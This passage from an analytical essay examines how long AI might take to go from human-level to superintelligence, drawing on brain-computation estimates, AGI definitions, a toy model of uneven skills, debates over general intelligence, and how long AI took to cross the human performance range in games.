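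The evidence for a limit on thinking itself is better. The senses process thousands of things in parallel, but people can pursue only one line of thought at a time. Zheng and Meister point out that someone at a party can follow one conversation but not ten. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although examining them all at once would be a great advantage. A computer with enough processors can examine many moves at once.

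### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but very hard to make them match a one-year-old at perceiving things and moving around. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has had far longer to refine seeing and moving than abstract reasoning, so people find walking easy and algebra hard.

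Abstract thinking therefore has to use brain circuits that evolved for other purposes. Zheng and Meister suggest that the earliest nervous systems steered animals towards food and away from predators. An animal is in one place at a time and can move in only one direction, so it had no use for considering several routes at once. They argue that human thought adapted these circuits to move through a space of ideas, and inherited the restriction to one path. The cerebellum, for example, which helps to control movement, has compartments devoted to cognition. Champions at memorising digits usually turn the task into navigation by imagining that they are walking through a familiar neighbourhood and leaving the items along the route. This evidence is only suggestive, and Zheng and Meister admit that their account doesn't explain how the brain's wiring enforces the restriction.

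The brain's hardware is poorly suited to some abstract work, such as arithmetic. The brain probably does the equivalent of trillions of calculations a second or more, by the estimates discussed below, yet most people need several minutes and a sheet of paper to multiply two ten-digit numbers. An ordinary computer chip does billions of such multiplications a second.

Moravec's paradox describes the present fairly well. AI systems can prove research-level theorems, but no robot can reliably tidy an unfamiliar kitchen. But image recognition is no longer a good example of a task that is easy for people and hard for machines. Jacob Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency* compares scores on ImageNet, a test that allows five guesses at what a photograph shows. Untrained people get about 75% right, trained people up to 95%, and the best AI systems of 2021 about 99%.

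If Moravec is right, machines should surpass people most in areas such as mathematics and programming, where evolution did least to prepare us. These subjects also make up much of AI research. But human weakness in them shows only that there is room for improvement. Zheng and Meister go further, saying that machines will excel at every task people now do, simply because computing power doubles every two years. This doesn't follow, because a faster computer doesn't help with a task that nobody knows how to program or train it to do.

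### What the brain does with less

The brain runs on about 20 watts, a fifth of the roughly 100 watts that an adult uses at rest. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip launched in 2022, uses up to 700 watts, and developers train large models on tens of thousands of these chips.

People also learn language from far less data than language models do. Someone who hears or reads 150 words a minute for five hours a day takes in about 330 million words by the age of 20. Meta trained Llama 3, an open-weight model from 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is more than 30,000 times as many. Cannell estimates a ratio of only about ten, partly because he uses GPT-3, which was trained on less data, and partly because he assumes that a person takes in five words a second continuously for 64 years, even during sleep.

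Cannell argues that the gap is smaller than it looks. People learn words alongside everything they see and touch, while a language model learns what "heavy" means from text alone. Much of the text on the internet is also repetitive or worthless, and a developer who selected it as carefully as a school selects books might need much less. He thinks AI has caught up in vision. A good model in 2021 matched trained people on ImageNet after training on about 100 labelled pictures of each kind of object, although it went over them several times.

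Cannell also claims that AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, reached champion level at Go after about 40,000 games, roughly as many as a professional plays in ten years. This seems to be an arithmetic mistake. He bases the figure on 100,000 rounds of training with 4,000 board positions each, which he totals as 4 million positions instead of 400 million. At his rate of 100 positions a game, the correct total is 4 million games. AlphaGo Zero, a closely related program, trained on about 5 million. People therefore need about a hundredth as many games as these programs. Cannell acknowledges that the brain learns more from each position it imagines, and that the programs compensate by simulating far more positions.

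People keep this advantage when they learn new tasks. A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, while companies have trained and tested self-driving cars over many millions of miles. But the teenager has already spent 16 years learning how objects and people move. Similarly, a language model can often pick up a new task from a few examples once it has been trained.

The brain learns more efficiently than today's AI, which proves that better learning methods are possible. But developers may have to find those methods before they can build an AGI, since an AI that needed a million examples to learn a new job would not count as one. In that case, the improvement would come before AGI and would not shorten the time between AGI and superintelligence.

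### How much computation the brain does

Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which compares four ways of estimating how much computation would be enough to do what the brain does. He measures computation in floating-point operations (such as additions and multiplications) per second, or FLOP/s.

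He puts most weight on modelling the brain's mechanisms. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each transmits 0.1 to 1 signals per second. If reproducing the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 operations, the total is between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s.

His other methods serve mainly as checks. He takes the computation AI needs to do the work of the retina or the visual cortex and scales it up to the whole brain. He also derives an upper limit from the brain's energy supply, using Landauer's principle, which sets the least energy needed to erase one bit of information. (This is the physicist Rolf Landauer, not the Landauer who measured memory.) Finally, he briefly considers how much information the brain's cells send one another.

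Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10^21. He stresses that the evidence is far from conclusive. He is a philosopher by training, and he suspects that the experts he spoke to leaned towards low estimates. The figures assume the right software and enough memory, and they cover running the system, not training it.

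An H100 does about 10^15 FLOP/s at the precision that AI developers commonly use. On Carlsmith's central estimate, a data centre with 100,000 of them has the raw computing power of 100,000 brains. If a brain's true requirement were 10^21 FLOP/s, the same data centre would have a tenth of the power of one brain. On the central estimate, AI companies already have far more computing power than one brain, so a lack of computing power to run a human-level AI has probably not delayed AGI. Better software might then be enough to go well beyond human level on existing chips. On the highest estimates, developers might need much more hardware, unless they find a way of thinking that needs less computation than the brain's.

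### Is the brain close to the physical limits?

Cannell argues that the brain is about as efficient as any conventional computer could be, and that superintelligence would take longer to follow AGI as a result. If the brain were a million times less energy-efficient than physics allows, engineers could still improve hardware a millionfold after building an AI as efficient as a brain. He estimates that this improvement would take about two decades at the usual pace, or much less in an intelligence explosion. If the brain is already near the limit, engineers will have made most of the possible improvement by the time they build such an AI.

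His calculation starts from Landauer's principle. Erasing a bit at room temperature takes at least about 0.02 electronvolts (a tiny unit of energy), but Cannell argues that a reliable computer needs about 1 electronvolt per bit. He adds the energy that signals lose along the brain's wiring, which he puts at up to about 1 watt. He then estimates that synapses do something like multiplication with about 8 bits of precision. The brain does this with streams of charged particles, about 100,000 per multiplication, which adds another 0.1 to 1 watt. The brain uses about 10 watts by his figures, so he concludes that it is within about a factor of ten of the limit.

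He explains the brain's slowness in the same way. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, a million times slower than a computer chip's clock, but a faster brain would use more energy and produce more heat. The brain also could not be much smaller without a better cooling system. If it had a tenth of its present radius and used the same power, it would reach roughly 900°C.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* argues in response that the laws of physics do not require most of this energy use. When erasing a bit, a computer can in principle recover part of the energy that represents it, so reliability does not have to take 50 times as much energy. A digital circuit could multiply two 8-bit numbers using less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's version. Moving information has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive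 drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Real wires lose energy, but existing superconductors would avoid the loss if cooled with liquid nitrogen.

Two physicists whom Carlsmith interviewed also doubt that the brain is near Landauer's limit. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert notes that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit, and he expects this to be very far from the limit. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel calls it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near it. Measurements in blowflies support their view. *Brain activity and cognition* reports that a fly spends about 5 × 10^−14 joules on each bit of visual information, about 17 million times Landauer's limit, but that this is still much more efficient than modern computers.

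In the discussion below the reply, Cannell agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation". He hadn't meant to rule out exotic machines such as reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, but he doubts that anyone will build a useful one soon. His narrower claim may well be right, and it leaves today's chips with limited room to improve. In his essay, he estimated that the chips of 2021 could become only ten to a hundred times more energy-efficient.

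Cannell's claim that the brain also stores and processes information efficiently is weaker. He thinks it is probably no coincidence that synapses can hold about 10^15 bits, which is also his estimate of everything a person's senses take in over a lifetime. Zheng and Meister calculate that even someone who memorised at full speed for 100 years without sleeping would take in less than 4 gigabytes, about a ten-thousandth of what the synapses could hold. On their account, the brain either wastes nearly all of its storage or needs it because it stores information inefficiently. Cannell's best evidence for efficient processing comes from vision, where the brain recognises an object in so few steps that few could be removed. One of his critics pointed out that he has no comparable argument about general reasoning, and Cannell accepts that the brain is probably bad at newer tasks such as multiplying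 large numbers.

Machines could outdo even a perfectly efficient brain by using more power, since a human brain can't draw a hundred times more power to solve a hard problem. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* argues that energy is not what limits AI. Electricity for an H100 chip costs about seven cents an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, which is very little compared with the price of the chip or a skilled worker's wages. A one-gigawatt data centre could run about 1.4 million of these chips, ignoring cooling and other equipment.

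Machines can also run faster by using more energy. By Cannell's figures, an artificial brain running a thousand times faster than a human one would use about 10 kilowatts. Nobody knows how to build this machine, but its electricity would cost about a dollar an hour, and it could do almost three years of thinking in a day.

When a critic suggested that AI developers could make more chips, Cannell answered that this takes time, and that Nvidia didn't yet produce a million high-end AI chips a year. It now sells several million a year. He was mainly arguing against a scenario in which an AI rewrites its own code and becomes vastly more capable within hours or days on the same hardware. His argument counts against that scenario, although an AI with poor software could still improve a lot without new chips. He doesn't claim that intelligence has a ceiling near the human level, and he expects AI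 to transform the world, reaching a "singularity" in about 2048.

His argument makes little difference if the interval is only a few years. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about 11-fold a year, and cheaper computation contributes only a factor of 1.5 to that. If chips stopped improving and the other trends continued, growth would fall to 7.5-fold a year, and a thousandfold increase would take about 3.4 years instead of 2.9. Over a decade or more, his argument could matter much more, because investment cannot keep growing 2.5-fold a year for long.

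## What "human-level" measures when abilities are uneven

The brain's weakness at tasks such as retrieval and arithmetic supports two opposite conclusions. One is that superintelligence would follow AGI very quickly, because an AI that had only just matched people at what they do best would already be far ahead at everything else. The other is that beating people at these tasks means little, since calculators and search engines did so decades ago and nobody thinks they are generally intelligent.

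An AI lawyer that judged cases and negotiated exactly as well as a good human lawyer would also have read more case law than any person could, and it could check a thousand contracts in a morning. No law firm would regard it as merely equal to its human staff. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, a blog that often discusses AI, argues that an AI that equals people in many ways but calculates much faster is "clearly a superhuman intelligence", and that AI has yet to achieve that equality.

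*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) reports the philosopher Susan Schneider's view that even if developers fixed all of a chatbot's weaknesses, they would have to "dumb down" its best skills to make it merely match a normal person. She warns that people who expect an AI that acts just like us to come before superintelligence might not notice superintelligence approaching.

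The argument for the opposite conclusion starts from the fact that a machine can have one skill without the others. Another commenter in the same discussion points out that a spreadsheet adds faster and more accurately than anyone, but isn't any smarter at it, because a correct sum is correct however it is reached. In people, mental abilities correlate, and psychologists call the factor that summarises these correlations *g*. Someone who is quick at mental arithmetic is more likely than average to be good at other mental tasks, so a short test can reveal a lot about a person's abilities, but not about a calculator's.

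Chess is the best-known example. In 1973 the AI pioneer Allen Newell wrote that chess involves planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, and many people thought a machine would need all of these to win. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 without most of them. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet concludes that Deep Blue's builders had learned how to play chess by machine, and that both the program and the knowledge were useful only for similar board games.

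This objection was stronger in 1997 than it is now. A single AI model can now write programs, prove theorems and translate novels, so success at one task is better evidence of success at others than it was for Deep Blue. But a model could still be very good at proofs without being able to run a six-month project.

An AGI would probably be far better than people at many tasks when it arrived, but AI systems' victories at those tasks today are only weak evidence that AGI will arrive soon. We can't infer from either conclusion how long it would take to get from AGI to superintelligence.

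### A toy model of the interval

Suppose all cognitive work consists of three skills, each measured in doublings above the best human. A score of +1 means twice as good as the best human, and −3 means an eighth as good. "Twice as good" might mean finding a document in half the time, or completing a project twice as long. In this example, an AI today scores +10 at retrieval, +2 at mathematics and −3 at long projects, and it gains 1.5 doublings a year in each skill. Human level means matching the best human at every skill, and superintelligence means being eight times as good (+3) at every skill.

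| Skill | Today | Year 2 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | +10 | +13 | +16 |
| Mathematics | +2 | +5 | +8 |
| Long projects | −3 | 0 | +3 |

The AI reaches human level in year 2 and superintelligence in year 4. In year 2 it is already about 8,000 times as good as the best human at retrieval and 32 times as good at mathematics, but it still needs two more years, because long projects have to gain three doublings. If retrieval had started at +20 instead of +10, the dates would be the same. When every skill improves at the same rate,

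interval = required margin ÷ growth rate = 3 ÷ 1.5 = 2 years

A huge lead at retrieval makes the first AGI more impressive and useful, but it does not shorten the time from AGI to superintelligence. The AI's worst skill still has to go from human level to far beyond it.

An average gives a different answer. Today's three scores average (10 + 2 − 3) ÷ 3 = +3, which would already make the system superintelligent, even though it can only manage projects an eighth as long as the best people can. Adding arithmetic to the list of skills would raise the average further without improving the system.

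The interval between human level and superintelligence depends heavily on how fast the weakest skill improves. If skill at long projects doubled only once every two years, the AI would reach human level in year 6 and superintelligence six years later, in year 12. If that skill doubled three times a year, the interval would be one year.

The interval between human level and superintelligence depends only on growth after human level, which might differ from growth before it. Suppose the AI learns to run projects by imitating records of how people ran them. Once it equals the best people, it has nobody left to copy, and its progress might fall from 1.5 doublings a year to 0.5. It would still reach human level in year 2, but it would not reach superintelligence until year 8. If AI had taken over the work of improving AI by year 2, growth might instead rise to 6 doublings a year, and the interval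 would be six months.

The skill that delays AGI may also be different from the one that delays superintelligence. Suppose mathematics gains only 0.1 doublings a year, perhaps because the remaining problems are hard. It is already at +2, so AGI still arrives in year 2. But mathematics does not reach +3 until year 10, so the interval is eight years. With constant growth rates, the interval is at least the margin divided by the growth rate of the last skill to reach human level. It can be much longer if another skill stalls just above that level.

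Some skills can't reach +3. A careful adult already plays noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine will ever be eight times better. This is one reason to define superintelligence by "virtually all" tasks instead of all of them. If an important skill such as predicting elections also had a low ceiling, an AI might never meet a definition that required all tasks, even if it was far ahead of people at everything else.

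The size of the margin is also a choice. At 1.5 doublings a year, an AI would need eight months to become twice as good as the best human and almost seven years to become a thousand times as good. The model also treats the skills as independent, but an AI brilliant at mathematics and programming might help its developers fix its weakness at long projects.

### Averages in real scores

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Following a leading theory of human intelligence, it divides cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, such as reasoning, visual processing and speed. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% overall, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the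 ability to keep learning from recent experience.

No ability can add more than 10% to the total, however far the AI surpasses people at it. Capping the toy model's scores at human level changes its average from +3 to −1, which is much more sensible. But an average can still hide a serious weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an AI with a total of 90% and no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores. The cap also prevents the scale from measuring the interval between AGI and superintelligence, because both would score 100%.

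Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, recalculates these totals with a family of averages that penalise weak scores more or less heavily:

M = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores, and p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, and GPT-5 scores 58% (a point more than in the original paper). As p approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes the nth root, and GPT-5 falls to 16%. When p is −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, and GPT-5 scores 0%. Fourati's preferred measure averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, and gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%.

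These figures are fragile. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so GPT-5 gets 16% only because Fourati replaces its zero with a tiny positive number. Replacing it with 1% would have given nearly 40%. But the figures do show that the same ten scores can put GPT-5 more than halfway to AGI or nowhere near it, depending on the choice of average.

As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the weakest score. Fourati reasonably considers this too crude for tracking progress, since the result changes only when the weakest ability improves. But the weakest important ability is the right measure for judging when AGI or superintelligence arrives, because both definitions require an AI to do well at virtually everything.

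### Does general intelligence exist?

Some critics think the whole comparison is confused. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of Wired magazine, argues in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept, because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Google's memory is also far beyond ours, but we don't call Google a superhuman AI, because we are better at many other things.

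The many dimensions of intelligence prevent an overall ranking only when each side is better at something. An AI that beat every person at virtually every task would rank higher however the tasks were weighted. Kelly's point is therefore a good reason not to ask whether today's AI is smarter than people overall, but it doesn't make the concept of superintelligence meaningless.

Kelly's better argument is that engineers face trade-offs and can't optimise everything at once. Two hundred years after the industrial revolution, machines as a group can outrun and outlift anyone, but no single machine beats an average person at everything physical. He expects the same of AI. The comparison is less convincing for software. It would be very expensive to build a crane that could also thread needles, but giving a chatbot a calculator costs almost nothing and doesn't make it worse at poetry.

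Chollet made a related argument in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He wrote that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence", and that human intelligence is specialised in the problem of being human, just as an octopus's is in being an octopus. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems.

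Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, answered him in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The theorem gives equal weight to every possible problem, and almost all of these have no pattern to find. The real world is full of patterns. Yudkowsky illustrates this with ways of predicting a coin that may be biased. One could always say that heads has a 73% chance, which works well for one particular coin. Or one could use Laplace's rule,

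probability of heads = (heads so far + 1) ÷ (flips so far + 2)

which gives about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. This rule can learn the bias of any coin, so it is more general. A person is more general still, and would notice if heads and tails strictly alternated, while Laplace's rule would go on giving each about a 50% chance. Nobody can beat guessing on a fair coin, but that doesn't make the three methods equally general. People can likewise walk on the Moon, where none of their ancestors lived, and octopuses can't.

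Yudkowsky's reply defeats the argument from the theorem but leaves open how general people are. In his 2019 paper, Chollet answers more carefully that human thinking is general "only in a limited sense", and he compares it to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim well, and bodies that evolved on the savanna can climb Everest and play basketball, but nobody is fit enough to live on Venus. Thinking has similar limits. People are good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They are also good at two-dimensional puzzles, much worse at three-dimensional ones, and effectively unable to solve four-dimensional ones.

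In December 2025, Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said on a podcast that general intelligence was "complete BS" and that people only seem general to themselves. His example was chess, at which "we suck" because we can't remember or search enough positions. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* also reports the reply of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise somewhat. But he thinks the brain is general because, like an idealised computer called a Turing machine, it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also finds it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, let alone the 747.

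LeCun and three co-authors responded the following February in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that what a brain could do with unlimited time is irrelevant, because real brains can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Magnus Carlsen, often considered the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by comparison with other people.

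They are right that allowing unlimited time is too generous. A person with enough paper could carry out a chess program's calculations by hand, but at one step a second, a billion steps would take about 32 years. A computer can do them in about a second. Hassabis is right that people have learned a great deal that evolution never prepared them for. The two sides mostly agree about what people can and can't do, but disagree about whether to call those abilities "general".

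LeCun's view of human intelligence also supports the argument from evolution that human level is not a natural ceiling for AI. His scepticism about AGI arriving in a year or two rests on a separate claim, that language models can't handle the complexity of the real world.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialised AI will beat general AI. They say an AI that folds both proteins and laundry is unlikely to fold proteins as well as one that only folds proteins. This may be true, but a superintelligence only has to be far better than people, not better than every specialised program, and it could use those programs itself.

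Chilson and Schwitzgebel raise a more serious difficulty. They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks and worse than people at others, and think people will probably keep some advantages as long as brains and computers work differently. Such an AI could transform science yet still fail at a few tasks any adult finds easy. Whether it counted as an AGI, a superintelligence or neither would depend on how many failures "virtually all" allows. Changing that number could shorten or lengthen the measured interval between AGI and superintelligence by years, even if the technology stayed the same.

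### Which human?

Anyone using a human yardstick has to decide which humans to compare AI with. In 2023 Google DeepMind proposed levels that compare AI with adults who have the relevant skill. As *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises them, a "Competent" AGI performs at the 50th percentile of these adults across most tasks, an "Expert" at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone.

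The choice of level makes a large difference in the toy model. Suppose the median skilled adult is at −2 for every skill, a quarter as good as the best human. The AI would match the median adult in eight months and the best human in two years. Superintelligence would still come in year 4, so using the median instead of the best would lengthen the interval between human-level AI and superintelligence from two years to three years and four months.

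DeepMind's levels also treat each system as either narrow or general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise this and propose five degrees of generality instead. They have a good point, because the interval between AGI and superintelligence starts when an AI becomes general, and an AI that gradually learns more tasks has no obvious day on which that happens.

A newer DeepMind framework uses a different comparison group. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing AI on ten mental faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition, and comparing it with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. If one in a hundred of these adults can read Japanese, an AI could reach the 99th percentile of the whole sample by reading it about as well as the weakest reader among them. To reach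 the 99th percentile of skilled adults, it would have to read Japanese better than almost everyone who knows the language. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that no practical sample would capture the full range of human ability, so even an AI in the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would need further tests.

Well under half of people are above the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, the share would be only one in 1,024, but they correlate, so it is higher. Nobody is an expert in every field, so an AI that matched capable people in each of their own fields would already have a wider range than anyone alive. A more demanding definition of AGI therefore leaves less to do before superintelligence.

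Different standards probably explain some of the mixed messages from DeepMind. In December 2025, its co-founder Shane Legg said that a "minimal AGI", able to handle many human cognitive tasks, could arrive as early as 2028. A month later, Hassabis described current systems as "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026). Hassabis has defined AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that people can, a much higher standard than Legg's.

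### Performance or learning, with tools or without

Chollet would rather measure how efficiently a system learns than what it can already do. A developer can improve a system's skill at a known task by building in knowledge or adding training data, so high scores don't prove that the system could handle anything new. His ARC-AGI tests therefore use unfamiliar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the latest version, in which an AI has to work out new game-like environments and its score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people.

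*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that definitions based on performance can be so loose that existing systems pass, while Chollet's may be so narrow that it measures a talent for one kind of puzzle. Like Chollet, Goldfeder and colleagues want to measure learning speed, but they would drop the human yardstick. They propose aiming for an AI that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't.

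An AI that learned as efficiently as people would probably become superintelligent sooner than one that only matched their present skills. It could practise tasks done on a computer much faster than a person could, and once one copy had learned a skill, its developers could give it to all the others. Learning to run a laboratory would take longer, because the AI would have to wait for experiments to finish.

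Tools complicate every definition of "human-level". Machines most clearly beat people at information retrieval, yet Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 only 4 points out of 10 for it. They tested how well the model retrieved facts from its own memory, and it scored zero for avoiding false ones. They regard a search engine as a workaround that hides this weakness, and say the same of long context windows, which developers use to make up for the model's lack of long-term memory.

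Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, partly because it is becoming impractical to separate the model from the rest of the system. They admit that this is a little like saying a calculator makes someone more intelligent. People should have the same tools when they take the test, which is important because a person with a search engine can also find one document among millions. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* goes further and suggests that people with computers, or people in organisations, are closer to being general intelligences than individuals are.

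Testing a model without tools is useful for finding out why it fails. Giving the AI all its tools makes more sense for estimating the interval between human-level AGI and superintelligence, because an employer or a laboratory doesn't care whether it remembered a fact or looked it up. The people it is compared with should have their usual tools and colleagues too, but no AI. If they could use the same AI, they could copy its answers, and even a superintelligence might never appear far ahead of them.

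## How long machines took to pass from weak to best human performance

Yudkowsky (2008), in *My Childhood Role Model*, places a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end of a long scale of intelligence, with the last two almost touching, whereas most people picture a scale that runs only from the village idiot to Einstein. He argues that the village idiot and Einstein have nearly the same brain. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and Einstein has at most a few minor genetic "engine tweaks", while a chimpanzee's brain differs far more from either. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006 and thought Einstein should be "way off on the right".

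In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), the blogger Scott Alexander writes that if Yudkowsky's scale is right, AI that reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and of a chimpanzee in 2030 might match the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day. An AI that crossed the human range in a day would probably not slow down at the top, so superintelligence would soon follow.

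Bostrom uses the same argument in *Superintelligence*. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018) objects that even if the distance is short, we can't infer how long developers would take to cover it. A commenter replied that any sensible measure of distance should have some connection with the time needed. That seems right, but the connection could be weak. Comparing brains shows how much evolution changed, and an engineer might find the same changes easy or very hard. The history of AI in particular fields is better evidence because it shows directly how long machines took to improve.

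### Crossing times in single fields

Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI progress, looked in each of several fields for the year when a machine first matched a weak human performer and the year when one first roughly matched the best.

| Field | Weak human level | Top human level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
| Draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
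| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 20 |
| Diagnosing eye disease | 1996 (already near expert level) | 2016 | 20 |
| Recognising images | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

Chess has the best records, because Elo ratings put people and programs on one scale. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% against them. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the time from beginner to best human play at about 49 years. The period starts in 1957, when a program played at a beginner's rating of about 800, according to a graph by Moravec that gives no source. It ends in 2006, when a program called Rybka reached 2902, above the highest rating any person has ever had (Magnus Carlsen's 2882, in 2014). Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997 doesn't count as the end, because a player can win one match without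 being stronger overall.

The dates for other games are rougher. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* starts with a program that Arthur Samuel showed on television in 1956. It ends with a 1994 match in which the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, but did not beat him before he withdrew with cancer. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) relies on informed guesses that programs could beat beginners by 1987. She ends with DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the top-ranked player in May 2017, and a version from that October that won 89 of 100 games against the May version. For the video game StarCraft, Korzekwa (2020) stops at a program that beat a strong professional who had come about 13th in that year's championship circuit, so programs may have taken a little longer to beat the best players.

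Image recognition looks like an exception, but the human range is much narrower there. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image* (2020) puts the weak end at 81%, the median score of five people who tried the test, and the top end at 94.9%, the score of one trained annotator. Nobody competes seriously at labelling photographs, so a talented person with years of practice might have done better. AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy* (2024) reports that people still outperformed the models in real applications nine years after machines had supposedly passed the best human score.

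The figures for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the retina, have the opposite problem. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* (Johnson, 2018) compares programs only with specialists, who on average detect 82% of cases and correctly clear 95% of healthy eyes. A program from 1996 detected 88% of cases but cleared only 84% of healthy eyes. Google's 2016 program detected 97.5% and cleared 93%, about as good as the eight specialists it was compared with. Johnson says programs took about ten years to cross the human range, although these two programs are twenty years apart. Either way, programs spent a long time just below expert level, and nobody measured when they passed an untrained person. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* mentions the same gap in the data for other tasks.

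How long the crossing took depends heavily on the starting point. As Alexander recounts, the best Go program of 1997 won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it a huge head start. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in a fair game, but in March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Go programs therefore took more than thirty years to cross the whole range, but only about six months to get from professional to champion. AlphaZero later taught itself to play beyond human level within hours. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* reasonably does not count this as a fast crossing, since people had spent decades finding a method that could do it.

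The interval between AGI and superintelligence also differs from the years from beginner to champion, because it covers only the top of the human range and what lies above it. Chess programs gained about 43 rating points a year between 1957 and 2006. After passing the best human, they gained about 47 points a year, and by July 2020 the best program was rated 3558. (Programs now get their ratings mostly by playing each other, so the comparison with people is inexact.) At 47 points a year, a program level with Carlsen would need eight or nine years to get 400 points ahead of him. Progress did not visibly slow down or speed up when programs reached human level.

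### Why the crossings took so long

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, thinks Yudkowsky is wrong to infer from the similarity of brains that the engineering is easy. She imagines a yard full of similar-looking rocket cars. Some can do a few hundred miles an hour, while others barely crawl because of a broken fuel tank. A mechanic could fix a broken one in an afternoon, because it already contains nearly all the design work of a fast car. But someone who has just built their first car, which does two miles an hour, might be two centuries away from a rocket car.

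People may differ in intelligence for a similar reason. New harmful mutations appear in every generation and selection removes them slowly, so people always carry different numbers of them. This mutational load would make some people cleverer than others however hard it was to design a better brain, so variation among people shows how brains can be impaired but little about how to improve them. Hsu's picture of thousands of rare, slightly harmful variants fits this explanation well. Grace adds that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, yet when AI could do as much as a dead person, it was not close to matching a living one.

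This is a good answer to the inference from similar brains, but it doesn't explain why the crossings were slow, because an engineer might still have found the whole range easy. Alexander also complains that it doesn't address the original puzzle, since the gap between a mouse and an average person still looks far larger than the gap between that person and Einstein. A commenter asked Grace whether computers might quickly become better copies of one design. She answered that developers already build the best AI they can, so they have no broken copies to repair. The commenter's idea looks better now than it did in 2015, because developers have since made language models much more capable partly by training larger networks of a similar design.

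Differences in practice between human players probably explain much of why chess programs took 49 years to get from beginner to champion. A commenter on *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) points out that ratings reflect training as well as general intelligence. Two people with equally good brains could easily be a thousand points apart if one had studied chess for twenty years. Yudkowsky's claim is about brains, so the 49 years don't directly refute it. But employers and laboratories need trained experts, and an AI has to get from novice to expert somehow.

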